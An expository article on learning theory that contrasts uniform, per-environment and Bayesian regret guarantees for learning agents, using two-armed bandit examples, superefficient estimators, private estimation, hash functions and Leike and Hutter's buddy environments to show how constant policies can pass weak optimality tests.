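# Uniform and per-environment guarantees for learning agents, and the problem of lucky constant policies

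## What does a performance guarantee for an agent say?

A performance guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that limits how far the agent's results can fall short of the best possible results. Statisticians and computer scientists prove such theorems about agents that must act to learn about their environment, such as a website choosing between two adverts, a clinical trial assigning patients to treatments, or a robot in an unfamiliar building. Nobody knows beforehand which environment the agent will face, so the theorem has to cover a set of possible environments. It can give each environment its own limit, set a single limit that holds for all of them, or limit the average shortfall across them. These guarantees differ greatly in strength, even though their wording is almost the same.

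Much of the difference concerns luck. An agent that always takes the same action does perfectly in any environment where that action happens to be the best one, without learning anything. In those environments, it does as well as an agent that learned what to do.

### Agents, environments and regret

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The aim is a large total reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

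A history is the list of everything that has happened so far, such as "left lever, no coin; right lever, one coin" after two steps. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, after any history. One example is "pull the lever that has paid more often, and toss a coin if they are tied". A constant policy, such as "always pull the left lever", takes the same action whatever the agent observes. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. The past may affect these probabilities, as in a vending machine that runs empty after its tenth sale, or make no difference, as in a slot machine with fixed odds.

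The horizon is the number of rounds over which rewards count, such as the next 10,000 visitors to a website. When there is no natural end, theorists instead use a discount, a set of weights that shrink with time and have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting, the reward in round t has weight γ^t, with γ below 1. If γ = 0.99, about 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls on the next 459 rounds, so the effective horizon is about 459 rounds. The effective horizon grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so "a longer horizon" can mean either more rounds or a γ closer to 1.

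The regret of a policy π in an environment ν over n rounds, written Rₙ(π, ν), is the expected reward of the best policy for ν minus the expected reward of π over those rounds. If the best policy would earn 70 coins on average and the agent's policy earns 60, the regret is 10. This is a demanding comparison, because the best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment from the start would choose.

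An environment class is the set of environments that a guarantee covers, such as all two-lever slot machines with fixed odds. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a larger class means the learner knows less about its environment. They also warn that it is impossible to prove much about a class that is too general.

### Two arms and two environments

The simplest environments in which an agent has something to learn are bandits, where the reward depends only on the current action and chance. William R. Thompson introduced such problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then in people, who pulled the left or right arm of a purpose-built "two-armed bandit".

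Two bandit problems are enough to illustrate most of what follows. Each has two arms and lasts 10,000 rounds, and each play wins one coin or nothing.

| Environment | Arm 1 pays with probability | Arm 2 pays with probability | Best policy | Expected wins of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | always arm 1 | 5,000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | always arm 2 | 7,000 |

In both environments, the worse arm's mean reward is 0.2 lower than the better arm's. Jamieson shows in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits* that, in general, regret is the sum, over the worse arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. Regret here is therefore 0.2 times the expected number of rounds on the wrong arm, and it lies between 0 and 2,000. Choosing an arm by a fair coin toss in every round gives a regret of 1,000 in both environments, while the constant policy "always arm 1" has regret 0 in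 A and 2,000 in B.

The agent cannot learn which environment it is in by playing arm 1. A play of that arm wins with probability 0.5 in both A and B, so any sequence of wins and losses on it is equally likely in either, and even 9,000 rounds leave the odds between A and B unchanged. Only arm 2 provides evidence. Each win on it multiplies the odds in favour of B by 7/3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and each loss divides them by the same factor. Seven wins and three losses in ten plays turn even odds into odds of about 30 to 1 for B.

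A policy can gather the evidence with little regret. Suppose it plays arm 2 for the first 101 rounds, stays with it if it has won more than half of them, and otherwise switches to arm 1 for good. The trial adds 101 × 0.2 = 20.2 coins of regret in A and none in B. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, the chance of a wrong choice is at most exp(−2 × 101 × 0.2²), or about 0.0003. A wrong choice adds at most 0.2 × 9,899, or about 1,980 coins of regret. The policy's regret is therefore below 21 coins in A and below 1 in B.

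These figures are expectations. In a single run, chance moves the total by more than that, since the number of wins in 10,000 plays of arm 1 has a standard deviation of 50. Taking the expectation averages out luck with the coins, but a lucky policy still has small regret in the environment where it does well. A lucky policy is one that does well in one environment without using any evidence about which environment it is in.

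### Four forms of guarantee

Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that earns as much reward as possible in any environment of a class. The statement is deliberately vague about how much reward in one environment is worth giving up for more in another. Regret has the same difficulty, since a policy has a separate regret in each environment. The four statements below resolve this tradeoff in different ways. E is the environment class, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The policy π may depend on the number of rounds n.

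The weakest statement is that for every environment there is a policy with no regret in it:

∀ν ∈ E ∃π: Rₙ(π, ν) = 0

For the pair, "always arm 1" works in A and "always arm 2" works in B. In almost any class, each environment has some policy that works in it, and this has nothing to do with learning. If rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum, then each environment has a best policy, which has zero regret by definition.

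A per-environment guarantee, also called nonuniform, puts the policy first. There is one policy whose average regret per round becomes as small as anyone likes in every environment, after a delay that may depend on the environment:

∃π ∀ν ∈ E ∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: Rₙ(π, ν)/n ≤ ε

The waiting time N comes after ν in the line, so it may vary without limit between environments. A class is learnable if some policy, or family of policies, achieves this guarantee. A trial that lengthens slowly with the horizon achieves it, but the 101-round trial does not, because its tiny chance of a wrong choice stays the same however long the run. As the run lengthens, its average regret per round therefore approaches 0.2 times that chance instead of zero.

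In a uniform guarantee the bound, too, comes before the environment. There is one policy and one bound, and the policy meets that bound in every environment of the class:

∃π ∃f ∀ν ∈ E ∀n: Rₙ(π, ν) ≤ f(n)

The bound f(n) can grow with the number of rounds n but cannot depend on ν. It must grow more slowly than n to be of much interest, because every policy satisfies f(n) = n when rewards are between 0 and 1. For the pair at 10,000 rounds, the trial policy meets a bound of 21.

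The last form needs a prior, a set of weights w(ν) on the environments that sum to one. There is a policy that is good on average under those weights:

∃π ∃f ∀n: Σ w(ν) Rₙ(π, ν) ≤ f(n), with the sum over all ν ∈ E

The left-hand side is the Bayesian regret. The trial policy has a Bayesian regret below 11 when A and B each have weight one half. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that averaging turns a criterion with many objectives into a single number, so finding the policy that minimises it is an ordinary optimisation problem.

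A uniform guarantee gives the same bound on Bayesian regret under every prior, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If f(n)/n tends to zero, a uniform guarantee also gives a per-environment guarantee. The converses do not hold in general.

### Why the order of the words matters

The order of "every" and "there is" changes the meaning of a sentence. If every lock has a key that opens it, the key can depend on the lock. This does not imply that there is a key that opens every lock, which would be a master key that someone must pick before seeing the lock.

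Bajnok and Francis (2021), in *Secrets and Quantifiers*, make this comparison for a guessing game in which changing the order of the quantifiers turns a true statement into a false one. One player holds a secret list of four positive whole numbers. The other names four numbers of their own and hears the sum of the products, position by position. For every secret, there is a single question that identifies it. If the secret is (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the question (1, 5, 10, 20) gets the answer 36, which no other secret gives. But no single question works for all secrets. The same question gets the answer 236 for both (1, 1, 21, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 11), and Bajnok and Francis show how to build such a pair for any question. They remark that the right question always exists, "though we can't know the question in advance". Similarly, an agent in an unknown environment has a best policy but can't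 know in advance which policy it is.

Putting the policy first removes that problem, but it still matters whether the waiting time comes before or after the environment. With finitely many environments, this order makes no difference in principle, because the longest of the waiting times works for all of them. With infinitely many, there may be no longest waiting time. For example, suppose there are infinitely many buttons, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in environment k only button k pays, one coin per press. A policy that presses the buttons in order until one pays, and then keeps pressing that one, loses k − 1 coins in environment k, so its average regret tends to zero in each environment. But no policy has a useful uniform guarantee here, because for any number of presses n there are buttons that the policy will almost certainly not have reached, and in the environments where those buttons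 pay, it loses nearly all n coins.

The same distinction is well established in the theory of classification, where the unknown is a probability distribution P over labelled examples. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) gives two definitions that differ in whether the number of examples the learner needs may depend on P. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) show that in some problems one algorithm's error shrinks exponentially fast for every distribution, with constants that depend on the distribution, while no algorithm has a single error bound that shrinks and holds for all distributions. They regard the uniform version as too pessimistic for practice, since the source of the data usually stays fixed while the learner collects more. This objection is fair when someone can keep measuring the error and wait, but weaker when a user needs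 to know beforehand how long to wait.

A change of order can also be easy to miss in a formula. Jamieson first analyzes a policy that plays each of two arms the same number of times and then stays with the one that has the better average. Its regret over T rounds is at most Δ + 8 ln(4T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the arms. The length of the trial depends on Δ, so the bound describes a different policy for each gap rather than one policy for every such bandit, and choosing the right policy requires knowing the gap. The same policy works for A and B because the gap is 0.2 in both. Jamieson then analyzes a method that drops arms as the evidence against them builds up. This method needs the horizon but not the gaps, so its regret bounds apply to a single policy whatever the gaps are.

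### Uniform over what?

"Uniform" means that one bound holds for all members of some collection at once, and authors apply the term to several collections besides sets of environments.

One of these is a set of candidate policies. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is about estimating from stored data how well policies would perform. With high probability, the estimates for all policies in a set must be within ε of the true values at the same time. Accuracy for one policy fixed beforehand would not be enough for a designer who picks the policy with the highest estimate, because that choice favours overestimates.

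A guarantee can also cover a set of accuracy levels. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee as a promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will have a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. The user fixes ε in advance. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) introduced Uniform-PAC bounds, which limit the number of episodes with an error above ε for all values of ε at once.

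The same work relies on uniformity over time. Its confidence intervals hold simultaneously at every episode of an endless run with probability 1 − δ, whereas a weaker guarantee would allow a separate chance of failure at each episode. Its bounds depend on the environment only through the numbers of states and actions and the episode length, so they are also uniform over all environments of a given size, which makes the theorem uniform in three senses.

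From here on, we specify whether a bound is uniform over policies, accuracy levels or time. "Uniform guarantee" on its own means that one bound holds for every environment in the class.

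## Why do policies that ignore all evidence pass some tests?

A constant policy can even beat every policy that learns in an environment that suits the constant policy. For example, any policy that can find out whether it faces bandit A or bandit B must score worse in A than "always arm 1".

### Scores on the pair

The 101-round trial of arm 2 relied on knowing that arm 1 pays with probability 0.5 in both environments. Someone without that knowledge has to try both arms. One policy is to play each arm 300 times and then stay with the one that won more often. In either environment, 300 of the first 600 plays go to the worse arm, which costs 300 × 0.2 = 60 coins.

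The policy may also end up with the worse arm. We can bound the chance of this by pairing the first play of the better arm with the first play of the worse one, the second with the second, and so on. This gives 300 differences, each between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0.2, and the policy chooses wrongly only if their average is zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2 × 300 × 0.2²/2²) = exp(−6), or about 0.0025. A wrong choice costs 0.2 × 9,400 = 1,880 coins, so it adds less than 5 coins to the expected regret, and the total is at most about 65. Treating the 600 plays as separate variables gives a tighter bound of exp(−12) on the chance of a wrong choice, which leaves a regret barely above 60, almost all of it from trying both arms.

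| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Always arm 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss in every round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 101-round trial of arm 2 | below 21 | below 1 |
| 300 plays of each arm, then the better one | at most 65 | at most 65 |

In A, "always arm 1" ranks above both learning policies. Even a cleverer learning policy would rank below it, because only a policy that cannot learn has zero regret in A. To have zero regret there, a policy must never play arm 2. But arm 1 behaves identically in A and B, so a policy that never plays arm 2 in A never plays it in B either, and its regret in B is the full 2,000.

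If the class contains only A, even the stronger guarantees don't exclude lucky constant policies. "Always arm 1" then meets a uniform guarantee with the bound f(n) = 0, and its Bayesian regret is also zero because the only possible prior puts all its weight on A. Any class with a single environment is learnable, however strange or hostile the environment is, because the best policy for that environment already achieves the guarantee. Learnability is a property of a set of environments, and no environment is unlearnable by itself. A claim that an agent has low regret therefore means little without a stated class, and for the class {A} it may mean only that the designer picked arm 1.

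### Hotelling's objection to Fisher

Statisticians met this problem in 1930, in a dispute about how to estimate an unknown number from data. Ronald Fisher had promoted the method of maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. He believed that no other method could be more accurate in large samples.

*Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (Vovk, 2009) divides Fisher's claim into two parts. Let θ be the true value, n the number of observations, and I(θ) the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with θ. The first part is that the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, multiplied by √n, is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/I(θ). The second is that if another estimator's error, scaled the same way, is approximately normal with mean 0, its variance is at least 1/I(θ).

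The American statistician Harold Hotelling wrote to Fisher in November and December 1930 to ask what the theorem meant. He observed that someone who knew the true value could devise an estimation method with as small a variance as they liked, and that such a method "might happen to be adopted even if the true value were unknown".

Vovk's bluntest version of the objection uses an estimator that returns the same value θ whatever the data are. If θ is the true value, the estimator's error is always zero, so its variance is also zero, which is below Fisher's bound of 1/I(θ). The second part of Fisher's claim is therefore false if taken literally. Statisticians call an estimator superefficient at a value where it beats this bound.

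A coin lands heads with unknown probability p. The maximum likelihood estimate of p is the share of heads, and the inverse Fisher information, 1/I(p), is p(1 − p). If p = 0.5, the share of heads in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.05, while an estimator that always outputs 0.5 has no error. If p = 0.7, the constant estimator is off by 0.2 however many tosses there are, while the share of heads is typically within about 0.0005 of p after a million tosses.

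Hotelling also saw that the objection is hard to answer, because the theorem must compare maximum likelihood only with a special class of estimators, and that class must be defined without using the true value, which nobody knows. Fisher replied with a new proof. According to Vovk, it covered only data with finitely many possible outcomes, and only estimators that are smooth functions of the observed frequencies and are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true value whatever it is. The constant estimator is not consistent, because it converges to the true value only when that value equals the constant. But requiring consistency alone is not enough, because Joseph Hodges later built a consistent estimator that is superefficient at a point the statistician chooses.

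Restricting which estimators may compete has also drawn criticism. Vovk quotes the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz, who remarked that anyone can become the chess champion of their town if someone arbitrarily declares the better players ineligible. A constant estimator is not a strong competitor, but the objection applies to any eligibility rule whose only justification is that it produces the desired winner.

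Vovk also narrows the objection using the theory of computation. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any accuracy. There are only countably many programs, so almost all real numbers are not computable. Vovk proves that, under a regularity condition on the statistical model, a computable estimator can be superefficient only at computable values of θ. This rules out most possible values, but most of the values people would guess are computable, such as one half for a coin or zero for the difference between two medical treatments.

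### Private algorithms and hash functions

The same kind of trivial winner turns up in differential privacy, the requirement that an algorithm give nearly the same distribution of outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record. The output then reveals little about any individual. Private algorithms add random noise to meet this requirement, which makes their answers less accurate, and their designers want to know when the loss of accuracy is as small as possible. One candidate standard is instance optimality, which requires the algorithm to do as well on every dataset D as the best private algorithm that someone could choose knowing D.

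Dick, Kulesza and colleagues (2023), in *Subset-Based Instance Optimality in Private Estimation*, point out that this standard is too strong. Suppose the mean income in D is $60,000. A program that always prints "60,000" is perfectly private, because its output does not depend on anyone's data, and it makes no error on D. Every dataset has such a program, so a single algorithm that matched all of them would need zero error on every dataset. No private algorithm can achieve that.

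Here the lucky program is the benchmark instead of the candidate. Regret uses a similar benchmark, but this does less harm because an agent can gather evidence over many rounds and come close to it. The 300-play policy, for example, falls short by only about 60 coins out of thousands. A private algorithm, however, has to conceal some of the evidence it already has.

Dick and colleagues propose making the benchmark's task harder. The rival algorithm may still know D, but its score is now its worst expected error on D and on every dataset formed by deleting up to 1/ε records from D. Here ε is the privacy parameter, and smaller values mean more privacy. With ε = 0.1, up to ten records can be deleted. In a dataset of 1,000 households with incomes of up to $100,000, deleting ten can move the mean by as much as about $1,000, so a program that prints one fixed number can no longer be right every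 time. For means, Dick and colleagues construct a single private algorithm whose error stays within a logarithmic factor of this weaker benchmark on every dataset.

In cryptography, a program that only prints a fixed answer can defeat a hash function, though everyone may be unable to write that program. A hash function such as SHA-512 turns a message of any length into a string of 512 bits. Its users rely on nobody being able to find a collision, which is a pair of different messages with the same output. Collisions must exist because there are more messages than outputs, and *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) notes that they exist even among messages no longer than the output. So for any fixed hash function, there is a short, fast program that prints a collision because the two messages are already written into it. This means that no fixed hash function meets the natural definition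 of security, that no efficient program finds a collision. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that, for SHA-512, people mean instead that no human being knows such a program.

The traditional fix is to define security for a family of hash functions, each with its own key. The program is fixed first, then a key is drawn at random and given to it as input. The program's score is its probability of finding a collision, averaged over keys, much as Bayesian regret is averaged over environments. Hard-coding one collision helps little, because that collision generally fails for other keys.

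Rogaway objects that this misdescribes practice. SHA-1 is one fixed function, and the US standards agency that published it never indicated that it had drawn the function at random from a family. Rogaway keeps the function fixed and changes the theorems. The cryptographer gives an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision. This replaces the theorem that if an attack exists then a collision-finding program exists, which is trivially true.

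Constant policies are easier to find than collisions, since anyone can write down both "always arm 1" and "always arm 2", but they don't know which one to use. In both cases, a successful program can exist without its existence helping anyone succeed.

### Removing dominated policies

One natural repair for agents is to discard only the policies that another policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much in every environment of the class and more in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Statisticians call an estimator that passes the same test admissible. The test avoids Wolfowitz's complaint because nobody has to decide beforehand which competitors are sensible.

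For the pair of environments, dominance rules out some bad policies, such as tossing a coin in every round to choose an arm. A better policy plays each arm once and then stays with the one that won. If the arms tie, it tosses a coin once to choose between them. This policy settles on the better arm with probability 0.6 in both environments, which lowers the regret from 1,000 to about 800. It also does better than tossing a coin every round in every two-armed bandit with fixed and unequal odds.

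But dominance does not remove the constant policies. A policy that dominated "always arm 1" would need zero regret in A, and only a policy that never plays arm 2 achieves that. Likewise, only a policy that never plays arm 1 has zero regret in B. The 300-play policy does fail the test, because its regret is at least 60 in both environments and the 101-round trial dominates it. On this pair of environments, then, a sensible policy that learns fails the test, while two policies that cannot learn pass it. There is a good reason for the learning policy to fail, since in a class this small the odds of arm 1 are known in advance and testing that arm is wasteful, but there is no similar reason for the constant policies to pass.

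Constant estimators usually pass for the same reason. The estimator "0.5, whatever the tosses" has no error when p = 0.5. A rival that is never worse must also have no error when p = 0.5. Every sequence of tosses can occur at that value, so the rival must always return 0.5, which makes it the same estimator. The argument works whenever the same data are possible under every value of the unknown number.

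A constant guess can be dominated when some data rule out some values of the unknown quantity. Suppose that a bus arrives at a random moment in the hour after an unknown time θ, and that someone always guesses that θ is noon. A better rule is to guess the possible value of θ closest to noon, which is noon itself if the bus comes between noon and one o'clock. If the bus comes at 1.20, θ cannot be earlier than 12.20, so a guess of 12.20 is sure to be nearer the truth than noon. When θ is noon, both rules guess noon, so the better rule is never less accurate and dominates the constant guess.

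In bandits, too, a policy can get evidence without giving up reward. Suppose that arm 1 always pays a coin in one environment and never pays in another, where arm 2 always pays. The policy "arm 1 until it fails to pay, then arm 2" matches "always arm 1" in the first environment. In the second, it misses one coin, while "always arm 1" misses one in every round. So dominance can remove a constant policy when the policy's own action reveals that the environment is a different one, because learning this requires no sacrifice of reward relative to the constant policy. Dominance no longer removes such policies when the class becomes large.

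### Buddy environments

Bayes-optimal policies, which the dominance test was meant to admit, do pass it. Such a policy maximises the average expected reward under a prior that gives every environment a positive weight. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any finite or countable class of environments. If another policy earned at least as much in every environment and more in one of them, its weighted average would be higher, because all the weights are positive. But the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest possible average, so no such policy exists.

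Hutter had proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal in that class. This was considered one of the positive results about AIXI until Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in that class.

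Their proof uses what they call buddy environments. A policy's buddy environment rewards that policy and gives nothing to a rival. They suppose that some policy σ dominates a policy π and derive a contradiction.

1. Since σ earns more than π in at least one environment, the two policies must differ. So there is a history h that both policies can produce, after which π takes one action, a, and σ takes another. Let this choice come in round k. Choose h so that rewards from round k onwards still count for something.
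2. Now construct a new environment. In the first k − 1 rounds, it produces the observations and rewards recorded in h, whatever the agent does.
3. In round k, the environment checks the agent's action. If the action is a, the reward is 1 in that round and in every later round. If it is anything else, the reward is 0 from then on.
4. In this environment both policies arrive at h with equal rewards. Then π takes action a and receives 1 for ever, while σ receives 0 for ever. The value of π is therefore higher by the total discount weight of the rounds from k onwards.
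5. A program can simulate the environment, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. This is so even if no program can calculate the whole of π. The environment therefore belongs to the class, and σ does worse than π in it, so σ does not dominate π.

The example of free evidence shows how the theorem works. Let π be "always arm 1" and let σ be "arm 1 until it fails to pay, then arm 2". They act differently once the first play of arm 1 pays nothing. In the buddy environment, the first play pays nothing on either arm. If the agent plays arm 1 in the second round, it receives a coin in that round and every later one, but if it plays arm 2, it never receives anything. With the discount γ = 0.99, π earns about 98 here and σ earns 0. Staying with arm 1 after it fails is the only way to earn anything in the buddy environment, although it would be unreasonable in the earlier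 example, where a single failure proved that arm 1 never pays.

The rival policy also has buddy environments, where switching to arm 2 leads to a coin in every later round and staying leads to nothing. Whenever two policies differ in a way that can affect their rewards, each beats the other in some environment, so no policy dominates any other and the test rejects none of them.

Leaving out the more exotic computable environments would not remove buddy environments, which Leike and Hutter note are only finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes. In this standard model, the environment is always in one of finitely many states, which the agent may not see, and what happens next depends only on the state and the action. The buddy environment in the example needs four states, one for each of the first two rounds and one for each of the two endings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement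 Learning* also proves the theorem for a smaller class than the original one. It is enough for the class to contain every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate, without those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

In two-armed bandits with fixed odds, the reward for an action never depends on earlier choices. This class therefore contains no buddy environments, which is why dominance could still reject coin-tossing there. The test rejects fewer policies as the class grows to include environments in which one choice determines all later rewards. These larger classes also require the fewest assumptions from the designer.

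None of this contradicts Hutter's 2002 statement that Pareto optimality should count as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* later repeats. A necessary condition may allow some bad policies, but it is useful only if it rules out others, and Pareto optimality rules out no policies in the class of all computable environments.

Hutter had already proposed a more demanding condition, balanced Pareto optimality, in 2002, because a large gain in many environments can be worth a small loss in a few others. It requires that no other policy have a higher average reward under the chosen weights. Suppose that A has weight 0.9 and B has weight 0.1. If a policy meets the condition, any change to it that loses 10 coins in A can gain at most 90 coins in B. Unlike dominance, the balanced condition ranks all policies, but the ranking depends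 on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that the average of any computable policy, including a constant one, can be brought arbitrarily close to the best possible by choosing a "dogmatic" prior on the computable environments.

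## Is it enough that an agent eventually learns in every environment?

A per-environment guarantee excludes constant policies without making the designer choose weights for the environments. It requires one policy to succeed in the long run in every environment of the class, with no common deadline. "Always arm 1" fails because it loses 0.2 coins per round forever in environment B. Researchers use versions of this requirement for bandits, classification and general agents. All these versions exclude constant policies, but they also admit policies that behave like constant ones for longer than anyone is likely to observe them.

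### Consistent policies

Lattimore and Szepesvári call a bandit policy consistent over a class if, in every environment of the class, its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of the number of rounds:

∀ν ∈ E ∀a > 0: Rₙ(π, ν)/n^a → 0 as n → ∞

Regret of (ln n)² meets this condition, but regret of √n does not, because it grows as fast as n^0.5. The regret of "always arm 1" in B is 0.2n, so the constant policy fails. The policy that plays each arm 300 times and then picks one permanently also fails because, as in the 101-round trial, its small chance of a wrong choice never shrinks.

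To be consistent, a policy has to keep testing. For the pair A and B, it can test arm 2 in ever sparser rounds, so that about (ln t)² of the first t rounds are tests, or about 85 in 10,000 rounds and 191 in a million. In all other rounds it plays arm 2 if that arm has won more than half of its tests, and arm 1 if not. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong choice in round t is at most about exp(−0.08(ln t)²). This falls so quickly that wrong choices lose a limited number of coins in total, however long the run. The tests lose about 0.2(ln n)² coins over n rounds in A and none in B, so the policy is consistent.

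The terminology varies. *Optimal Data Driven Resource Allocation under Multi-Armed Bandit Observations* (2018) calls a policy "consistent" if its average regret per round tends to zero, and "uniformly fast" if it meets the stronger condition above. Despite the name, a uniformly fast policy need not have a single regret bound that holds in all environments. Lai and Robbins used the stronger condition in 1985 to prove that regret must grow at least logarithmically, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts.

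A policy that plays arm 1 for a billion rounds before it starts testing arm 2 loses 200 million coins in B during the delay. This loss is a constant, and any positive power of n eventually exceeds it, so the policy is consistent. At round 10,000 its regret in B is 2,000 coins, the same as that of "always arm 1", and its average regret does not fall below 0.01 coins per round until about round 20 billion. Because the class has only two environments, a single waiting time covers both, but that time is too long to be useful in practice.

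The delay could be any finite number of rounds, so no record of an agent's behaviour, however long, can show that its policy is inconsistent. A record can't show that the policy is consistent either. A policy that settles on the better arm within 101 rounds and then switches to arm 1 for good after a billion is inconsistent, but anyone with 10,000 visitors to a website should prefer it to the delayed learner.

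### Consistency for every source of data

In classification, the learner receives labelled examples and produces a classifier, such as a spam filter. A learner is universally consistent if, for every probability distribution of the data, its expected error converges to the lowest possible. Bousquet and colleagues credit Stone with the first proof, in 1977, that such learners exist. Stone used local averages, as in nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new case from the most similar earlier ones. A learner that always produces the classifier "never spam" is not universally consistent, because its error stays above the lowest possible whenever some of the mail is recognisably spam.

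Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, extend the idea to learners that must act. Their example is a shop that sees each customer's history, recommends products and finds out only whether the customer bought what it recommended. To be universally consistent, the shop must in the long run earn as much reward on average as any fixed rule for turning histories into recommendations, however customers respond.

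The shop never learns how customers would have responded to other recommendations. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this missing information does not restrict the sequences of customers from which the shop can learn when the number of possible actions is finite. With a continuum of actions, universal consistency is impossible unless the rewards vary continuously with the action. A learner can eventually find the button that pays among the numbered buttons described earlier. But if there is a button for every real number between 0 and 1, for any learner there is a button it will almost surely never press, and that may be the only one that pays.

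### One policy or a family of policies

For agents that discount future rewards, the long run is the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Theorists multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ so that values and regrets lie between 0 and 1 whatever the horizon. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. Using "always arm 1" at every discount doesn't meet this definition for A and B, because its regret in B is 0.2 for every γ.

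A family of policies can achieve more than a single policy, because each member is built for a known horizon. Suppose a company must build a factory on one of two sites, and only one will ever earn money. Each round, the company can order a survey, which identifies the right site with probability 0.7. The company earns nothing until it builds, and afterwards it can never move. The class contains two environments, one for each possible good site.

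A policy for discount γ can order about 1/√(1 − γ) surveys and then build on the site that most of them indicate. With γ = 0.9999 that is 100 surveys, and the delay loses about 1 per cent of the value. As γ approaches 1, both this loss and the chance of building on the wrong site tend to zero, so the class is learnable. But no single policy can do this for all discounts, because it has to build after a finite number of surveys that doesn't depend on γ, and any finite set of surveys can indicate the wrong site. The policy's chance of error therefore stays the same as γ approaches 1, and its regret cannot tend to zero in both environments. In an ordinary bandit, a single policy can avoid this problem by testing forever.

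Because the definition allows a family of policies, a user also can't infer anything about an agent from its policy belonging to a family that learns a class. For example, a family that uses "always arm 1" for every γ up to 1 − 10⁻¹² and good learners for every larger γ still learns the pair A and B.

### How fast does the error fall?

One way to strengthen "eventually" is to prescribe the shape of the learning curve while leaving its constants free. A small example shows how this can help. Suppose a learner knows the right label for every case except one, which occurs with probability p and has label 0 or 1. If that case appears among the n training examples, the learner knows its label from then on. Otherwise, it guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

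The learner makes a mistake on a new case only if three things happen: the new case is the unknown one (probability p), none of the n examples showed it (probability (1 − p)^n), and the coin lands wrong (probability 1/2). The expected error is therefore p(1 − p)^n/2. For a fixed p it falls exponentially in n. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst p for a given n, which is p = 1/(n + 1), with an error of about 1/(2en), where e ≈ 2.718.

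| Probability p of the unknown case | Error after 10 examples | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0000013 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |
| Worst p for that number of examples | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |

The values in the bottom row fall only tenfold when the number of examples grows tenfold, because a different p is the worst each time, so no single source of data has that learning curve. Bousquet and colleagues criticize PAC learning on these grounds, since its worst-case error bounds trace the upper edge of all possible learning curves.

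They propose universal rates instead. A class of classifiers is learnable at rate R if a single algorithm has expected error at most C·R(cn) after n examples, for every distribution P that classifiers in the class can fit with error arbitrarily close to zero. The constants C and c may depend on P. They prove that every nontrivial class falls into one of three cases: its best rate is exponential (e^−n), its best rate is linear (1/n), or it requires arbitrarily slow rates. In the third case, the error still tends to zero for every P, but for any rate there is a P on which the error exceeds that rate infinitely often.

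A guessing game separates the cases. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong, which is allowed as long as some classifier in the class still fits all the declared labels. If the opponent has no strategy for continuing forever, the best rate is exponential.

Threshold classifiers, which output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, are an example. If the threshold is a whole number, the learner can predict 0 until the opponent declares that some label is 1. If that happens at 1,000,000, at most a million thresholds remain, and the learner can halve their number with each further mistake, so it makes at most about 20 more. The number of mistakes is always finite, but no single limit covers every case, because the opponent could have started at a larger number. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent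 can keep halving an interval forever, and the best rate is linear.

Arbitrarily slow rates arise when the opponent can also continue forever in a harder version of the game. In round k of this version, the opponent names k points, the learner labels them in any way it chooses, and the class must still contain a classifier that fits those labels.

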